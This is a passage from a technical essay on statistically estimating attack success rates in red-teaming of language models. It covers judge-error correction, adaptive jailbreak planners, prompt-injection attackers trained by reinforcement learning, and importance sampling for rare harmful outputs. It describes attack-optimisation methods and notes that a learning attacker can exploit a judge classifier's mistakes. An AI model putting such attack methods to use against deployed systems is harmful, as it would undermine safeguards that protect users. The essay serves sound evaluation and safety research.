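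$$p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

For G, this is $(0.41-0.35)/(0.95-0.35)=0.10$, and for H it is $(0.299-0.02)/(0.95-0.02)=0.30$. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction requires $s > f$, because otherwise the judge does no better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when $s$ and $f$ are close, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error.

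The team has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from an audit sample, a random set of attempts that people label without seeing the judge's score. Each technique needs its own sample, because with a single pair of error rates for all techniques, the formula shifts and stretches every recorded rate in the same way and cannot change the ranking. If the team used the average false-positive rate of 18.5% for both techniques, G's corrected rate would be 29% and H's would be 15%.

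*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the human labels unevenly between real successes and real failures to narrow the interval. This helps because a small error in $f$ changes the estimate by $(1-p)/(s-f)$ times that error, while a small error in $s$ changes it by $p/(s-f)$ times that error. For G, an error in the false-positive rate matters nine times as much as the same error in sensitivity. A five-point error in $f$ moves G's estimated rate by 7.5 points.

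With a judge this poor, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can be worse than ignoring the judge. Suppose people label 100 random attempts with G. About 90 will be real failures, and the team can use them to estimate $f$ with a standard error of five points. The corrected rate then has a standard error of about eight points, compared with three for the share of real successes among the 100 labels.

A better estimator for a separate audit combines both sources. Let $a$ be the share of recorded successes that people confirm and $b$ the share of recorded failures that people mark as successes. Then

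$$\hat{p}=r\,a+(1-r)\,b.$$

For G, $a$ is about 23% and $b$ about 1%, which gives 10%. This estimator is the two-outcome case of what *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* calls the efficient influence function estimator. Like AIPW, it uses the judge's prediction for every attempt and corrects the judge's average error with the human labels. With 100 random labels, its standard error for G is slightly below three percentage points. Labeling 100 recorded successes and 100 recorded failures instead brings the standard error below two.

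Some teams label only the recorded successes, which takes less work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplies each attack's recorded rate by the judge's precision, the share $a$ in the formula above. In one comparison, the attack with the highest recorded rate had the lowest rate after this correction. The correction removes false positives but leaves out real successes that the judge missed. For G, the result would be 9.5% instead of 10%, but the gap would be larger with a judge that often misses real successes.

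The correction can bring back the winner's curse. Corrected rates vary more than recorded ones, so a team that audits ten techniques and reports the highest corrected rate is again partly selecting for luck. The team should use the audit to choose a technique, then run fresh attempts with it and label a new sample of those.

### Three judges and 100 repeated requests

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) compared three ways of scoring eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests per model. The first, a refusal check like Red-Bandit's, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second, a trained classifier, gives each response a risk score. The third, a graded judge using the model Qwen3-30B, checks for refusal and rates how specific and convincing the answer is.

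These are the results for four of the attacks, each over 150 combinations of request and model:

| Attack | Refusal check | Classifier | Graded judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The low-resource language attack ranked first of the eight attacks under the refusal check and last under the graded judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A planner that learned from a refusal check would use most of its budget on this attack.

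The graded judge recorded far more successes than the classifier for DeepInception and PAP, so it isn't simply stricter. Disagreement alone can't show which judge is right. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure the graded judge's accuracy, and both PAIR and PAP used the same Qwen3 model while constructing their attacks.

In a separate experiment, the researchers sent each of the 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times at a standard randomness setting. On a single attempt, all three methods had recorded a success rate of 0%. Within 100 attempts, the refusal check recorded 100%, the classifier 80% and the graded judge 50%. The researchers read the responses informally and estimated the rate at about 42%. Some responses that the automated methods counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

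Repeating a request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors would record a success on 39.5% of goals within 50 attempts even if every attempt failed. By the same formula, a rate of 0.7% would produce the graded judge's 50% within 100 attempts, if it scored all 100 responses. The informal reading suggests that most of those successes were real, but the judge's accuracy on single responses could not have shown that. The same problem affects Shukla and colleagues' 97%. If their judge wrongly accepted 6% of failures, it would record a success within five draws on 27% of the goals where every attack failed.

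To audit success within $K$ attempts, people therefore need to label goals as well as single responses. For a goal with a recorded success, they can read the responses that the judge accepted and stop at the first real success. For a goal with no recorded success, they have to read all $K$ responses, so a team can usually check only a small random sample of these goals.

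## Technique sets that are enormous or keep changing

The estimates so far have mostly been for techniques on a fixed list, each with enough attempts to have its own record. Some systems instead assemble every attack from parts, and the possible combinations far outnumber the attempts in any campaign. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* describes one such system, which draws on 50,500 goals and 13,311 techniques that other researchers had collected from the internet. There are more than 8 trillion ways to choose one goal and two techniques from these collections.

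Each trial follows the same steps:

1. The system draws 500 combinations at random as candidates.
2. A small neural network predicts how likely each candidate is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. This gives every candidate its own normal distribution.
3. The planner takes one random draw from each distribution and uses the candidate with the highest draw. This is Thompson sampling with a network in place of separate records.
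4. A judge model scores the target's reply, and the network learns from the score.
5. If the attack succeeded, the system bars that combination from all later trials.

The network receives each goal and technique as ten numbers that represent its meaning, so each result also changes the predictions for similar combinations. This lets it learn from 10,000 trials in such a large space.

The main experiment used one technique per combination and compared two versions of the planner with purely random combination. The "subtle" version explores more, and the "aggressive" version commits sooner to what has worked. Each entry in the table comes from 10,000 trials, and the number in brackets is how many different goals were among the successes.

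| Target | Random combination | Subtle planner | Aggressive planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

On Llama 3 70B, the aggressive planner had five times as many successes as random combination but reached only about 20% more goals. It averaged more than four successes per goal reached, while random combination almost never succeeded twice on the same goal.

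### Rates that 10,000 trials can and cannot estimate

Even with one technique per combination, there are 672 million possibilities, and 10,000 trials can cover at most 0.0015% of them. Almost every combination in the log has a single attempt, so its raw success rate is either 0% or 100%. IPW doesn't help. A combination must be among the 500 candidates to be used on a trial, so its chance of being used is at most 1 in 1.3 million. If it is used once and succeeds, its IPW estimate is at least 13,400%.

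Because the system bans reuse of successful combinations, it can never check whether a success was a fluke. Each combination's record ends with its first success, which produces the same bias as stopping a campaign at the first success. The ban made almost no difference in this experiment. If the system drew candidates evenly, barred combinations would have come up only about 20 times among the 5 million candidates in the aggressive run on Mistral. With a few thousand combinations, the ban would matter much more because it would steadily remove the ones that work. The success rate would then fall even if the system chose at random and the target didn't change.

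Averages over many combinations are easier to estimate. For example, attempts on many different goals all contribute to a technique's rate $p_k$ over a fixed distribution of goals, so the system doesn't have to repeat any combination. With 13,311 techniques, though, 10,000 random trials provide less than one attempt per technique on average, so an analyst has to estimate rates for families of similar techniques. The researchers sorted the subtle planner's successful techniques against Llama 3 70B into nine families, but estimating a family's success rate requires counting its failed attempts too. If a team sorted all the techniques into nine families of equal size, 10,000 random trials would give each family about 1,100 attempts. At a success rate near 9%, the standard error would be just under one percentage point.

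The average over all combinations is easier still. The random run estimates it directly, and the 8.8% for Llama 3 70B has a standard error of only 0.3 points. (An automatic filter redraws attacks that stray from the topic, so strictly the average covers attacks that pass the filter.)

A frozen planner also has a well-defined success rate, because every trial uses the same selection rule. For example, Shukla and colleagues trained planners on Mistral and then ran them for 5,000 trials on Llama 3 70B without further learning. The aggressive planner succeeded in 25.4% of trials and the subtle one in 18.4%, each with a standard error of about 0.6 points.

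The transferred planner's 18.4% is higher than the 15.5% of the subtle planner that learned on Llama 3 70B itself, and the researchers describe this as retaining 119% of the performance. The comparison favors the transferred planner, which already had 10,000 trials of training, while the 15.5% includes early trials when the network had learned almost nothing. A fair comparison would require freezing both planners and testing them on new trials.

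They also tested a frozen planner on 400 goals it had not seen in training, with up to 150 attempts per goal. It succeeded on every goal against Mistral and on 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. These figures count a goal as a success if any attempt worked, so they aren't comparable with the per-trial rates above.

### Overlap and effective sample size

An analyst could try to recover the random-combination rate from an adaptive log, without a separate random run, using only the selection probabilities of the 500 candidates in each trial. If the planner used candidate $j$, which it had probability $e_j$ of selecting, the analyst weights the result by $(1/500)/e_j$, as in the IPW estimate for a reference mix. Because the candidates are a random sample of all combinations, the weighted results average to the random-combination rate over repeated trials.

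The estimate is unbiased, but it is precise only if the planner often picks combinations that matter to the average. Statisticians call this agreement between the log and the mix of interest overlap. A common measure of it is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2},$$

where $w_t$ is the weight of attempt $t$. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If each result has variance $\sigma^2$, the average $\sum_t w_tY_t/\sum_t w_t$ has variance $\sigma^2\sum_t w_t^2/(\sum_t w_t)^2$, which is $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. The weighted log is therefore as precise as $n_{\text{eff}}$ equally weighted attempts.

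Suppose a planner makes 95 of 100 attempts with a group of techniques that makes up only 9.5% of the reference mix. Each of those attempts gets a weight of $0.095/0.95=0.1$. The other five attempts have to represent the remaining 90.5%, so each gets a weight of $0.905/0.05=18.1$. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 1,639, which gives an effective sample size of $10{,}000/1{,}639\approx 6$. For success rates near 50%, the standard error is about 20 percentage points, compared with five for 100 equally weighted attempts.

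IPW can be inaccurate even when no weight is enormous. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) studied rules for deciding which people should receive an offer or a treatment, and kept every selection probability at 0.02 or above, so no weight exceeded 50. IPW still often missed the accuracy target, mainly because the rule that collected the data disagreed with the rule under evaluation. As the two agreed less, the median effective sample size fell from 56% of the log to 42% and then 19%, and IPW's failure rate under the most selective logging rose from 8% to 13% and then 32%. Making the logging rule more selective without changing its basic ranking of people lowered the effective sample size only from 56% to 52%.

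Effective sample size therefore depends on both the log and the question being asked. An aggressive planner's log may be good evidence about another aggressive planner but nearly useless for estimating the random-combination rate.

Li also found that the measure was good at ranking data-collection methods by risk but poor at showing which of several questions one log could be used to answer. No single cut-off worked across datasets. When the analyst had to estimate the selection probabilities, IPW's failure rate rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%. When the model of those probabilities was poor, a high effective sample size even indicated a worse estimate. A red team should therefore record the probabilities during the campaign.

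The effective sample size can also be high when a log happens to contain no attempts from a large part of the mix. If the planner in the example used the neglected group on only 1% of attempts, 37% of logs with 100 attempts would contain none from that group. All the weights in such a log would be equal and its effective sample size would be 100, although it would have no evidence about 90.5% of the mix. A simple check is to average the weights, which should come to about 1 but here would come to about 0.1.

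### A share of random trials

The better remedy is to collect some data that needs no weights. Before each trial, the system could, with probability 0.1, pick uniformly at random from the 500 candidates instead of using the network's draws. Each random trial's chance of success is the average rate over all combinations, whatever the network has learned by then, so the raw success rate of these trials is unbiased and ordinary confidence intervals apply.

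Suppose, for example, that in each trial the planner divides 99% of its selection probability evenly among ten favourites and 1% among the other 490 candidates. A favourite has a weight of 0.02 and any other candidate a weight of 98. In 10,000 trials, the planner would use the others about 100 times, and the effective sample size would be about 104. With a 10% random share, the roughly 1,000 random trials alone would give an effective sample size of 1,000. Adding the other 9,000 trials, with weights based on the combined selection probabilities, would raise it only to about 1,100. The random trials thus provide nearly all the information about the baseline, and the analyst can use them without exact probabilities from a neural network.

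On Llama 3 70B, 1,000 random trials would estimate the 8.8% success rate with a standard error of 0.9 points. Using them in place of the aggressive planner's choices would lose about 360 of its 4,500 successes. The rule for selecting random trials never changes, so if their success rate falls during a long campaign by more than chance can explain, the target, the judge or the way the system writes attacks must have changed.

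### A library that grows

New techniques can also enter during a campaign. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads recent research and implements new attack methods. It adds a method to its library once the method succeeds on at least 30% of a set of validation goals, and revises methods that fall short. A language model then chooses among the library's methods, guided by their past success rates and costs.

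An overall success rate that weights all techniques equally changes whenever the library does. If four techniques average 40% and the system adds six that average 10%, the overall rate falls from 40% to 22% even though the target hasn't changed. A team can avoid this by fixing the reference mix to one version of the library and reporting results for new techniques separately.

The entry test also inflates the records of new techniques. Suppose the system tests a technique with a true success rate of 25% on 20 goals. The technique passes if it succeeds on six or more, which happens 38% of the time, and its average record when it passes is 35%. Revising and retesting gives a weak technique more chances to pass by luck. Zhou and colleagues store the result of this test as the technique's first performance record, so an analyst should count only later attempts.

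A technique added halfway through a red-team campaign has a selection probability of zero before then, so its estimated success rate covers only the second half. If the target changed during the campaign, a comparison with older techniques has to use only data from the second half.

### Three tournaments against changing targets

RedTWIZ's results in the Amazon competition show how hard it is to interpret a success rate when both sides change. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that five attacking systems each had 200 scored conversations with each of five defending models. A code-analysis tool and human experts judged the conversations. Each attacker's final score was its success rate multiplied by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were, averaged over the five defenders.

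The table compares RedTWIZ with all five attackers. The raw rates and the averages over attackers come from the published results for each pairing and each team.

| | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTWIZ, final score | 27.83% | 34.93% | 12.29% |
| RedTWIZ, raw success rate | 28.3% | 36.5% | 12.9% |
| Average final score of all five attackers | 30.0% | 31.1% | 25.1% |
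| Highest final score | 42.3% | 36.4% | 55.9% |

RedTWIZ changed from one tournament to the next. Horal and colleagues entered the first with four techniques and no planner. For the second, they had seven techniques and a UCB planner, and the organisers had added 200 unscored probing conversations per defender. For the third, they refined the techniques and added the planner for goal categories. The defending teams were also improving their models during this time.

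Horal and colleagues attribute the drop in the third tournament partly to tougher defenders. The other attackers' results only partly support this, because the best of them scored higher in that tournament than any attacker had before. The defenders also trained on attacks from earlier rounds. Sahai and colleagues believe this caused the large swings in the rankings, since a successful attacker gave the defenders more examples. RedTWIZ came second in the second tournament and last in the third, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

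Sahai and colleagues also conclude that the defenders became safer with each tournament, as they learned to resist attacks like those they had already faced. Averaged over all attackers and defenders, the raw attack success rate went from 31.2% to 32.7% and then 26.8%. These figures can't confirm the conclusion, because the attackers were changing too. To isolate the defenders' progress, the organisers could have replayed one fixed set of attacks against every version of each defender.

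RedTWIZ's average final score over the three tournaments is 25.0%. This average gives equal weight to three versions of RedTWIZ, each tested against a different generation of defenders, so it doesn't estimate the last version's success rate against the last defenders and is a poor forecast for a fourth tournament. Sahai and colleagues suggest ranking teams by weighted averages over several tournaments. That is reasonable for a competition, where the aim is to even out luck, but a developer who wants to know how safe the current model is needs results for that model.

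### What the estimators measure when rates change

A change in the target during a campaign affects some estimators more than others. Suppose a developer patches the target halfway through 1,000 attempts, on a schedule unrelated to the campaign, and technique A's true success rate falls from 60% to 20%. The planner uses A with probability 0.9 before the patch and 0.1 after. If every attempt had used A, its success rate over the campaign would have been 40%.

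| Estimate for A | Average result |
|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 56% |
| Adaptively weighted estimate, square-root weights | 50% |
| IPW | 40% |
| Raw success rate since the patch | 20% |

The raw rate is too high because 450 of the 500 attempts with A came before the patch. More attempts at the same proportions would make this figure more precise but no closer to 40%. The adaptively weighted estimate of Hadad and colleagues gives noisy periods less weight, which is harmless if every period has the same true rate. Here the noisy period also has the lower rate, so the weighting changes what the estimate measures. IPW gives both halves their full weight.

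The ordinary intervals for UCB, the simulation method of Cho and colleagues, and the bias formulas from the earlier sections also assume that each technique's rate stays fixed. The bias formulas need this because they compare a raw rate with a single true value.

IPW's 40% is a correct average over the campaign, but the patched target has a rate of 20%. To estimate the patched rate, the analyst should use only the attempts since the patch. About 50 of those would use A, which gives a standard error of nearly six points.

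### A separate outcome for every attempt

*Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* proves that IPW and AIPW remain valid even if success rates change over time. In its setup, each attempt $t$ has an outcome $Y_t(k)$ for each technique $k$, which is 1 if that technique would have succeeded on that attempt and 0 otherwise. These outcomes can follow any pattern over time, but they are fixed rather than random, and the planner's choice of technique is the only source of randomness.

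The estimand becomes the technique's average over the attempts in this particular campaign,

$$\bar Y(k)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}Y_t(k).$$

The earlier proof that IPW is unbiased still works here. Each term now has expected value $Y_t(k)$ instead of a fixed $p_k$, so the estimate has expected value $\bar Y(k)$. The proof does not assume that one attempt resembles the next.

The drawback is that the usual variance estimate is too large, because an analyst sees only one technique's outcome on each attempt and can't fully separate variation in the outcomes from randomness in the planner's choices. In the patch example, the IPW estimate's true standard error is 3.1 points, but the estimated one is about 3.4. The intervals are therefore slightly too wide, and in long campaigns they contain the true average at least as often as stated. For AIPW, the paper gives a variance estimate that is less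 inflated when the running predictions are better.

The theory requires every selection probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes UCB. For intervals based on the normal distribution, the smallest probability must also shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 1% for a campaign of $T = 10{,}000$ attempts. Hadad and colleagues allow a faster decline because their weights damp the noisiest terms, but as the patch example shows, those weights can change the estimand. The selection probabilities must also either settle or, after an initial period, depend only on fairly recent attempts. A planner that discards old results can meet the second of these conditions even if its choices never settle, and it also suits a changing target.

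As with confidence sequences for a changing target, the changes must not depend on which techniques the planner used earlier. The three tournaments taken together violate this condition because the defenders trained on earlier attacks. Within one tournament, the rules barred manual changes and manual retraining between the probing and scored conversations, so an analyst can reasonably treat each tournament as a separate campaign.

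### Freezing the attacker before measuring

Some attackers have no list of techniques and learn by changing their own weights. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies such attackers for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page divert an AI agent from its user's task. The attacker is a language model that produces several attacks for each task, and training makes it more likely to produce attacks like those that worked. Each training step changes the attacker slightly, so the success rate in the training log is an average over many versions that no longer exist.

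He and colleagues describe earlier studies in which researchers trained such an attacker, discarded the training log and tested only the final version on tasks it had not seen. The attacker is fixed once training ends, so its raw success rate on a random sample of new tasks is unbiased, for the same reason that fresh attempts remove the winner's curse. New tasks matter because the attacker may have learned details that help only on the training tasks.

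A frozen attacker's success rate is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses it can find. He et al. compared two methods of training attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith's attacks succeeded 68.75% of the time during training and RL-Hammer's 33.39%. They then used each method's successful attacks to train the agent to resist injection. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the agent trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% for RL-Hammer's. They attribute the gap partly to attackers that settle on a few strategies and keep rewording them. A test of the attacker's final version would count each rewording as another success and would miss strategies the attacker had abandoned.

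Freezing also leaves out what an attacker could learn during the attack. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an attacker that updates its weights after each batch of attempts on a goal and returns to its original weights before the next goal. A frozen control started from the same weights and had the same budget of 120 attempts per goal. Averaged over four targets and three starting attackers, the learning attacker succeeded on 72.4% of goals and the frozen one on 55.9%. Learning helped in all 12 combinations, by between 9 and 23 percentage points.

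Some of this gain may come from the judge's errors. The learning attacker trains on several scores, including the confidence of a classifier that also helps decide whether an attack counts as a success. It can therefore learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, which the frozen attacker can't do. Having people label a sample of each attacker's attempts would show how much of the 16.5-point gap is real.

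Resetting the learning attacker between goals makes it as easy to measure as a frozen one. Its attempts on one goal depend on each other, but no learning carries over to the next goal, so an analyst can count each goal as one result and use an ordinary confidence interval for the share of goals with at least one success. The team fixes the learning procedure instead of the weights, which makes the test closer to a real attacker who keeps adapting.

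Neither approach measures how much the result depends on luck in the original training. If two runs of the same training method produced attackers with true success rates of 40% and 60%, testing either one on 1,000 new tasks would give an interval of about ±3 percentage points. That interval would be correct for the attacker tested but far too narrow for the training method. To estimate the method's typical success rate, a team has to train several attackers from scratch and test each on new tasks.

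## Failures too rare to count directly

A few hundred attempts are enough to estimate the success rate of a fixed attacker that succeeds 40% of the time, but far too few to estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses. A failure here means an unwanted response from the target, which a red team would log as a success. Five hundred ordinary responses would contain no such failure 95% of the time. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error one-tenth its size would take about a million responses.

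Importance sampling can reduce that number greatly. The tester draws responses from a second distribution, the proposal, which fails more often than the target, and then corrects for the difference. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the target gives response $y$ to a certain prompt, $q(y)$ the probability that the proposal does, and $F(y)$ equal 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate from $n$ draws is

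$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,F(y_i).$$

It is unbiased because the proposal produces $y$ with probability $q(y)$, so the average contribution of each draw is

$$\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,F(y)=\sum_y p(y)F(y)=\mu.$$

The proposal must be able to produce every failure that the target can.

Suppose the target fails with probability 0.0001, the proposal fails with probability 0.5, and every failing response is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal. Each failure then has a weight of $1/5{,}000=0.0002$. The variance of one draw is $0.5\times0.0002^2-0.0001^2=10^{-8}$, compared with about $10^{-4}$ for ordinary sampling. With 500 draws, the standard error is 4.5% of the true rate instead of 447%. The target itself could give any of these failing responses, so one run both finds failures and estimates how often they occur.

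The weights work like those in IPW over techniques, but here the tester doesn't need a planner's records. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. A tester who can run both models can therefore compute $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ directly. The estimand is also narrower, usually the target's failure rate on one prompt rather than an average over the prompts or techniques an attacker might choose. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) instead estimates how often random inputs lead a model to produce a particular token when it always picks the most likely one, so all the randomness is in the input.

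### Estimates for 313 harmful requests

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that testing one response per request can miss many failures. They sent five open-weight models the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a public list of harmful requests, without using any attack technique. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it failed on 1.6% of requests. Across 10,000 random responses per request, it failed at least once on 74.0% of requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

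Some of these failures may be mistakes by the judge. Even with a false-positive rate of only 0.01%, a judge would wrongly flag an average of one in 10,000 harmless responses. Importance sampling doesn't correct these mistakes, because it estimates how often the judge records a failure, whether or not the failure is real.

The proposal is a modified copy of the target. A stronger modification produces more failures but also makes the weights more uneven, so Angell and colleagues tuned the strength on 10% of the requests and then used the same proposal for all of them. They could also switch to the unmodified target partway through a response. Tokens after the switch have the same probability under both distributions, so they don't change the weight.

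With 1,000 draws per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws. The comparison is a weak check at such low rates, because 10,000 ordinary responses would contain only one failure on average and none 37% of the time. It also excludes requests whose ordinary responses contained no failures, so for requests with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the remaining reference estimates would average 1.6 in 10,000.

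The failure rate also depends heavily on wording, so a low rate on one prompt is little protection against an attacker who can rephrase it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated rate rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. No feasible number of ordinary responses could confirm the first figure, and picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to overstate the true rate (the winner's curse). Fresh ordinary responses still support the general finding. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B failed at least once in 100 responses on 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

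### Confident underestimates

An unbiased estimator can still be too low in almost every run. Suppose the target has two kinds of failure, each with probability 0.00005, and the proposal produces the first kind with probability 0.4999 and the second with probability 0.0001. Half of the proposal's draws are failures, but 95% of runs with 500 draws contain no failure of the second kind.

In those runs, the estimate is about 0.005%, half the true rate, and a typical 95% interval is 0.0046% to 0.0054%. In most of the other runs, a single failure of the second kind has a weight of 0.5 and raises the estimate to about 0.105%, ten times the true rate. These rare overestimates bring the average estimate across runs up to the true rate.

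In the 95% of runs where the estimate is too low, the effective sample size of the observed failures looks perfect. The average weight doesn't reveal the error here either. It is about 1, as it should be, because the missing failures are such a small share of the target's responses.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) warns of this danger in safety tests of systems such as self-driving cars. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) explains that the draws cluster around the failures the proposal was designed to find, so the measured error is small and the set of failures looks smaller than it is. In an example from *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), a normally distributed quantity counts as a failure if it is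 at least 4 standard deviations above its mean or at least 4.04 below. A proposal centred at the upper threshold almost never reaches the lower one in 1,000 draws, so the estimate is about 46% too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mu^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

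Here $r$ is the proposal's failure rate, and $\chi^2$ measures how much its mix of failures differs from the target's. If kind $j$ makes up a share $a_j$ of the target's failures and $b_j$ of the proposal's, and the weights are equal within each kind, then $\chi^2=\sum_j a_j^2/b_j-1$. In both examples above, $r=0.5$ and the first term in the brackets is 1. The second term is zero for the even proposal and about 2,500 for the uneven one. A tester can easily measure $r$, but estimates of $\chi^2$ from the draws are least reliable when the proposal has missed important failures.

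Yang and colleagues train a copy of the target to produce a specified event more often, penalizing it for departing from the target's token probabilities. They strengthen the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. After 300 training steps, they stop training the copy and estimate the rate from fresh responses.

They tested this on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model, including events as rare as one in a billion. Most were a particular token appearing somewhere in the response, because the true rates of such events can be computed accurately. For each ordinary response, the researchers add up the target's probabilities of writing the token at each position, stopping once it appears. The average of these sums is the true rate, and a response contributes to it even if the token never appears.

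The method needed about 1,100 draws for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth, in a test on ten events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token responses. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million draws. Even counting training, the method was about 950 times as efficient. Ordinary sampling is better for common events, however. It was about 59 times as efficient for a sequence of words with a rate of 0.26%.

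These events are easier to handle than real safety failures because the token's probability provides a clear training signal. A harmful response can take many forms, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can't recover forms that the training signal consistently misses.

The ranking of estimators also depends on how error is measured. An estimator that always returns zero has a relative mean squared error of only 1, while a tenfold overestimate contributes 81. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error. Parulekar and Liu use a score that stays finite at zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily. In their tests on small models, their own estimator often did best when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, but a method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates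 counted for more.

### Sampling only from the target

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw every token from the target model rather than a proposal model, but spend more of the budget on partial responses that seem likely to end in failure.

Suppose the target has begun eight responses, each with a weight of 1/8. Seven look ordinary and one looks promising. The method groups similar beginnings and gives each group four places. It draws four from the seven ordinary beginnings and gives each of those four a weight of $(7/8)/4=0.219$, then makes four copies of the promising one, each with a weight of $(1/8)/4=0.031$. The target continues all eight independently, and the system may regroup them several times before they are complete. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the responses that fail.

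The estimate is unbiased however the system forms the groups. In a group with total weight $W$ and $m$ places, the system fills each place with beginning $i$ with probability $w_i/W$, where $w_i$ is that beginning's current weight. Each place has weight $W/m$, so the average weight given to copies of beginning $i$ is

$$m\cdot\frac{w_i}{W}\cdot\frac{W}{m}=w_i.$$

Poor grouping increases the variance but doesn't change the average.

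Liu and colleagues compared their method with Angell and colleagues' importance-sampling method on a small story-writing model, using 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. For one prompt with a failure rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version of Liu and colleagues' method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same variance, while importance sampling needed about 1.6 times as many. The average estimates differed from the reference failure rate by 1% to 4% for three versions of the new method and by 35% for importance sampling. These differences can't establish which method is more accurate, because the reference rate came from only 13 failures in about a million responses and has a standard error of 28%.

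They also tested Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 samples per method. In two categories of harmful request, with failure rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, the new method's estimates varied between runs by about 20% of the rate. Ordinary sampling with the same budget should vary by 16% to 19%, so there was no clear gain. In a rarer category, with a failure rate of 0.25%, the variation was 27%, compared with the 62% expected from ordinary sampling. There were only five runs, but the pattern fits a method designed for rare failures.

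The new method had its clearest advantage when the researchers widened the definition of failure after sampling. On another story prompt, the wider definition raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Using the old samples, one version of the new method estimated 28.5, while importance sampling estimated 12.1. The importance sampling proposal had been suited to the original failures and rarely produced the responses that now counted, so it gave the same kind of confident underestimate as in the example above, this time with a real model.

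The better versions group partial responses by the target's internal activity, which outsiders usually can't see. Liu and colleagues note that a tester without this access could use the judge's score instead. On the first story prompt, though, that version needed about 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling.

### What a campaign with no successes proves

Many red teams have no access to the target's token probabilities and simply report that no attack succeeded. Kaur calculates how strongly such a result supports a claim of safety. Suppose the question is whether the failure rate on a set of prompts is an unacceptable 1% or an acceptable 0.5%. If the prompts are independent, the likelihood ratio for no failures in $n$ prompts is

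$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-0.01}{1-0.005}\right)^n.$$

With 299 prompts, a target with a true rate of 1% would produce no failures with probability $0.99^{299}=4.95\%$, which Kaur calls the probability of false certification. Seeing no failures is weaker evidence for a lower rate than "below 5%" may suggest, because a target with a rate of 0.5% would also usually produce at least one. The likelihood ratio $\Lambda_0$ of the 1% rate to the 0.5% rate is 0.22. Multiplying the prior odds that the rate is 1% by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds, so even odds become about 4.5 to 1 in favour of 0.5%.

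The required number of prompts grows in proportion as the failure rate falls:

| Unacceptable rate | Prompts to keep false certification below 5% | Prompts to shift the odds tenfold towards half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
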